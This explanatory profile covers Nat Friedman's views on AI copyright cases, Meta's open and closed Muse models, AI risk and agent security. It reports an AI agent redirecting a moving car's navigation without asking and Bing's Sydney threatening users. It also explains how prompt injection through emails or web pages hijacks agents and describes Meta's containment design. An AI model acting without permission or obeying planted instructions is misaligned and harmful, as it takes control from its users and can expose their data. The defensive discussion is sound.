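Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in November 2022, a year after Friedman left GitHub. The judge dismissed most of their claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After further rounds of litigation, two claims for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act remained. That law forbids removing the author's name, licence and similar information from a protected work.

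On 16 September 2026 an appeals court rejected the claim under the Act. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the court's opinion, reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, rather than stripping it from an existing copy. The court refused to consider the programmers' other theory, about the input to the system, because they had forfeited it. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the result on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

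GitHub's victory did not confirm what Friedman wrote. The programmers had no copyright infringement claim left in the case, so the court had no reason to decide whether training was fair use. That question has come up in disputes over books and legal research.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. According to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The other case concerned Llama, the model Friedman had enjoyed running on his laptop. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Judge Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors who sued had to win decisively on harm to their market. They had produced no evidence of that harm, though other authors could bring better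 evidence.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, an appeals court, ruled the other way, against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed. Ross had used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to develop its own legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties in pending lawsuits to test how widely the reasoning applies, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

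In one of those lawsuits, authors and publishers are suing OpenAI in New York, and the parties were still arguing over fair use in October 2026. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, contends in a brief that training is not transformative and that AI companies can already buy licences in a working market. Sag (2026) replies in his amicus brief that training is highly transformative and that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. American courts had not settled the question as of 5 November, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

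Friedman's sentence is too broad under these rulings, because it matters how a company got the data and whether its product competes with the source. Being "public" makes little difference to the legal argument, since pirated books are also available to anyone who looks. Training on GitHub code might even be easier to defend than training on books, because programmers who give their work away lose no sales. They ask for credit instead, and fair use analysis has no obvious way to weigh that.

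### Meta closes its models, then opens some

Friedman's views are hardest to apply at Meta, which he now helps to run and which must choose what to release. Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open weights. But in July 2025, within weeks of MSL's founding, news outlets reported that its leaders, including Wang, had discussed giving up on Meta's largest open model and developing a closed one. At the end of that month, Zuckerberg wrote in a short essay on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

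In April 2026 MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, but did not publish its weights. Fortune (2026) noted that anyone could download and modify Meta's previous models, but few people could use Muse Spark outside Meta's own products. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

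The first, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. It was a less powerful model under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives two commercial reasons: running AI had become expensive, and businesses wanted more control over their models. Zuckerberg also had a political aim. He called for changes in the American approach to training data and distillation, and argued that restrictions at home help foreign competitors, as reported in The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push*. Open release and lawful training are connected here, since a company has a better case for looser data rules if it gives the public its models in return.

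Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free, so it is open-weight but not open-source in the usual sense. Meta gave the model extra safety training because outsiders would have the weights, and said it met the company's thresholds for the most severe risks. Testing against those thresholds is a real answer to the charge of recklessness. The extra training is a weaker one, because Meta also invites users to train the model further, and some could remove the safeguards that way.

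Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons. Muse itself already ran on a newer version of Spark than the one Meta released openly. Keeping its better models closed for now limits the damage from a mistaken release and also protects Meta's lead, so we can't tell from the policy alone which reason matters more.

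Friedman's part in these decisions is unclear. Wang's side of MSL trains the models, and Zuckerberg and Wang explained the decisions in public. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't mention Friedman. His fullest known statement on open models is from March 2023, when the model on his laptop was almost as good as GPT-3, and quoting it as his opinion of Muse Spark Open or Muse Wonder would be a mistake.

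## AI risk, safety work and regulation

Friedman has said much less about the dangers of AI than about its uses. In March 2023 he told Patel he had "increasing worries about safety issues", meaning misuse and something like industrial accidents. He distinguished these from "the hijacked version of safety", probably a dig at efforts to stop chatbots from giving offence. He wasn't particularly concerned about the short term, but he saw a small chance of really bad outcomes in the long term and admitted he didn't know what to do about them.

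His example was Sydney, the name Microsoft's new Bing chatbot used for itself in February 2023, when it threatened some of its users. Friedman said Microsoft had essentially released an unaligned AI, meaning one that doesn't pursue what its developers and users intend. He thought it wasn't scary only because "it wasn't hooked up to anything", and said it could have been scary if it had been able to post jobs on a site for gig workers. On this view, the danger depends on what a model can access as well as how it behaves. Three years later, Friedman was building a product designed to give AI that kind of access.

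### "A piece of code and a readme file"

Friedman expects the solutions, if there are any, to be mostly technical. He imagined "a piece of code and a readme file" (the instructions that come with software) with guidance for developers on what to use and avoid if they want an aligned AI.

Patel relayed a question from a Twitter user called Simian, who asked why Friedman invested in both AI capabilities and alignment when this seemed the best move only under "a very small set of beliefs". Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous shouldn't fund work that speeds it up, and someone who thinks it's safe has little reason to fund alignment. Friedman answered that he wasn't sure the two were opposing forces, and that each might turn out to be important for the other.

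There is decent evidence for this. Researchers who worried about alignment helped develop training on human feedback, which turned GPT-3 into something ordinary people could use. Safety research also depends on progress in capabilities, because nobody can study how a strong model misbehaves until one exists. At the April 2026 Stripe event, Gross said that fear about safety had begun to limit how quickly large businesses adopted AI. Companies that want to sell agents therefore have a commercial reason to make them safer, but only against the failures customers notice.

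The main objection is that capability work could bring dangerous AI before safety research is ready, even if it also helps alignment. Suppose safety researchers need ten years to find reliable methods, and dangerous AI is fifteen years away. If investment in capabilities brings the danger forward to eight years, the methods will come too late unless that investment also cuts the safety work to less than eight. ChatGPT supports this objection too, because its success set off a race among the big companies. Friedman's answer to Simian, which began "I guess we'll see", doesn't deal with timing.

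Friedman was also perplexed that there was "no open source technical alignment community". He saw a lot of philosophising, and a lot of work done in private by people who believed they shouldn't release it. He feared that for a while open source would have plenty of capabilities work and no alignment work.

This was an exaggeration even then. Neel Nanda had published TransformerLens, a free library for examining the inner workings of language models, in 2022. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, a toolkit for testing models, and Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, which helps researchers pick out concepts inside its open-weight Gemma models. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which AI agents probe another model for bad behaviour. Friedman got a good part of the community he hoped for, but these tools are mostly for finding out what is wrong with a model,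 and nobody has published the code and readme file that would reliably produce an aligned one.

### Power first, safety second

By April 2026 Friedman had given an AI model extensive access, including to his car's navigation. A few days after his OpenClaw agent had watched him drink water, he was talking to it about sleep while his Tesla drove him home. The agent recommended a magnesium supplement, and he said he didn't have any. The car then turned, and the agent told him it had redirected the navigation to a Whole Foods on the way, where he bought the magnesium.

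John Collison had already joked that Friedman had built the paperclip maximiser, the AI in a well-known thought experiment that pursues a harmless goal by any means available and ruins the world. The supplement did no harm, but the agent changed the route of a moving car without asking. Friedman seems to have been more delighted than alarmed, although he said he didn't know whether everyone would want this.

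Collison asked how anyone could sell such a thing to ordinary consumers. Friedman said a company can start with something perfectly safe and slowly add capabilities, or start with something that can do anything and slowly add safety. He thought the market had "pretty much spoken" for the second approach, because most people who use the coding agents Claude Code and Codex turn off permission requests. He didn't have the numbers, but said everyone he knew did it.

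The people Friedman knows are a poor guide to what consumers want. A programmer who turns off an agent's permission prompts can often undo any damage because the code is backed up, and the project may not be important. But someone whose agent sends the wrong email to an employer can't take it back. People may also turn off the prompts because they find them tedious, without having decided that the risk is acceptable.

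Friedman described adding safety as climbing "the nines", as in 99%, 99.9% and so on. Even an agent that gets each action right 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a thousand actions, if its mistakes are independent. At 99.99%, the chance falls to just under 10%.

These figures are much less reassuring when someone is attacking the agent, because attacks aren't random, and an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to everybody. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in an email or on a web page, and the agent may follow them with all the access its user has given it. This can happen because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is reading as text, and it can't reliably tell which text to obey.

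Friedman said that even the best models were still "trivially prompt injectable". He said he could take over someone's agent with a well-crafted message and have it send him their personal information or redirect their car. He admitted to being a little cavalier himself, but he didn't give his agent access to inboxes that strangers can write to, saying, "It's not safe right now."

His rule is sensible, since an attacker needs some way to get text in front of the agent, but web pages and shared documents can carry planted text too. It is also hard to persuade people to follow the rule, because email is one of the first things they want help with.

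### What Meta built around Muse

Less than five months after that talk, Meta launched Muse and encouraged people to connect their email to it. Whether this was reasonable depends on what Meta had added in the meantime. Sheasha (2026), an engineer at MSL, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the staff who tried early versions gave the software access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned".

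Meta trained the model to be wary of prompt injection, but designed the system on the assumption that this will sometimes fail. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a private computer in Meta's cloud. The agent runs in a sealed compartment within it, and even full administrator rights inside the compartment don't extend to the rest of the machine. The agent never sees the user's real passwords. Outside the compartment, independent models and classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs for attacks, among other things. All contact with the outside world must also pass through a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which the agent can't override.

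If a hostile email does fool the agent, the agent still can't reveal a password it has never seen or switch off checks that run where it has no permissions. But it can request actions that Muse is supposed to perform, such as forwarding a document. A person or a program then has to judge whether the user would want that document sent to that address, and isolation doesn't help with that. This seems to be the weakest point of any such system, because the permissions that make an agent useful are the ones an attacker would want to use.

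Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects fewer of them and less damage. At launch, Meta opened its previously private bug bounty to anyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. Friedman had called such attacks trivial in the spring, but Meta presumably thought they had become much harder, since it offered such large rewards.

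Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, however, warns that agents may behave unexpectedly after people have given them a considerable amount of personal data. The magnesium story is an example from Friedman's own life, and it happened without an attack by an outsider.

The Muse team only partly followed the second of Friedman's two approaches, because it added most of the safety measures before release. The title of his memo, "Trust Is a Must", suggests he wanted this from the start.

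### Will defenders win?

Friedman is more optimistic about ordinary software bugs. He told the Stripe audience that AI models had recently found decades-old bugs in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, which are among the most closely examined code in the world. He said open-source programmers used to believe their code was secure because so many people looked at it. Companies used to hire a team now and then to try to break into their systems, but he thinks they must now do this continuously because models can run all night.

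Friedman expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, because a company can refuse to release software until its own AI stops finding security holes. An attacker with an equally good model would then find little. Until then, he said, "stuff's going to get hacked constantly".

The argument works best for a rich company with new code. Friedman limited it to firms that can afford the computing and have a process for fixing flaws. Much of the world's software is maintained without either, including many open-source components that volunteers work on in their spare time. A fix also does nothing until people install it, and a hospital may run the old version for years. Attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed, and every change to the code can introduce another.

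Muse offered a small test of this in September 2026. Meta did roughly what Friedman recommends. It used AI agents to attack the product before release, paid outside researchers to look for holes, and then offered a bounty for the prompt injections it had missed. That fits his picture of a careful defender, but the picture is incomplete. Engineers can fix an ordinary bug permanently, but prompt injection comes from the way models read text, so Meta has to contain it instead. If companies put agents like Muse into everything, defenders could get ahead on ordinary bugs and still lose ground overall. One product launch can't settle a long-run forecast, and Friedman gave no date by which defence should be ahead.

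### A thin record on regulation

Friedman has little public record on AI regulation. He had an obvious occasion to take a side in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Fortune (2024) reported that its supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and its critics included the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. The legislature passed it but the governor vetoed it, according to a post on the bill's supporters on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

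Friedman is not known to have said whether he agreed with the other investors. His long June 2024 interview with Thompson doesn't cover the bill, which was then before the legislature. He is also not known to have commented on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He didn't bring up the EU's AI Act, or the proposal that federal law should override state AI laws, with Patel, with Thompson that June or at Stripe.

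Friedman doesn't avoid politics in general. He founded California YIMBY, which lobbies for the state to allow more housing. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, had earlier written housing bills that the group sponsored. This connection makes Friedman's silence a little more interesting, but it doesn't show what he thought of the AI bill.

His 2023 remarks don't show whether he supports regulation either. He said the readme file would be "prescriptive", but he pictured it as advice to developers and didn't say whether anyone should have to follow it. Someone who expects technical solutions could oppose regulation as premature, or support a law requiring everyone to use those solutions once they exist.

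### Aschenbrenner's fund and the accelerationist label

His investments are better documented than his politics. He told Patel that he wanted to invest "on the margin" in people doing alignment. One such investment was in Conjecture, a London start-up that named him and Gross among its backers when it launched in 2022.

His best-known AI bet is on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI might match human researchers by 2027, and that the United States had to get there before China. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, which invests mainly in publicly traded companies. Friedman, Gross and the Collison brothers were early investors, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026 the main fund had raised about $1.8 billion from 93 investors.

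Aschenbrenner's fund grew to $45 billion and nearly collapsed in July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relays reports that he had borrowed three or four dollars for every dollar of capital. At three to one, a 25% fall in the portfolio would wipe out the fund's capital, and some of its favourite stocks fell by 30%. He sold most of the public portfolio to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. The fund had about $10 billion left and was still up 80% on the year.

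None of this means that Friedman shares Aschenbrenner's opinions, and they clearly differed on the important issue of secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted the AI labs to guard their secrets for national security, while Friedman doubted that they would stay secret for long. Similarly, Friedman's investment in Conjecture does not show that he wants the strict limits on building more powerful AI that Connor Leahy, who ran the company, has called for.

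A commenter on chanamessinger's Effective Altruism Forum post argues that the fund's investors seem to care more about economic and technological development than about AI risk, so the fund will probably have incentives against slowing down for safety. The commenter names Patrick Collison, not Friedman, but the reasoning about incentives applies to anyone with money in the fund, since a serious slowdown in AI would hurt the companies it invests in.

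Neither Simian nor the forum comment calls Friedman an accelerationist, though their criticisms suggest he might be one. In arguments about AI, the word usually means someone who wants the technology to advance as fast as possible and regards attempts to slow it as the real danger. Friedman has funded AI companies for years and now leads products at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. According to 龙, he also helped draft Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo on Meta's plan for "personal superintelligence". When he described AI systems taking over AI research, he predicted chaos and "perpetual future shock" but did not suggest that anyone should slow down.

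Other evidence suggests that Friedman is not a committed accelerationist, since they tend to dismiss talk of catastrophe and he brought it up himself. He put money into alignment and told a hall full of potential customers that agents were unsafe while his own company was building one. Meta also kept Muse in-house until it passed its tests, though a company might do that just to avoid embarrassment.

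The label fits the effect of Friedman's work better than it fits his stated beliefs. He wants AI to advance and has spent his money and time on that goal, but he treats the risks as real engineering problems that somebody should be solving. In his interviews with Patel and Thompson and on the Stripe stage, he did not say what would persuade him that development should slow down.
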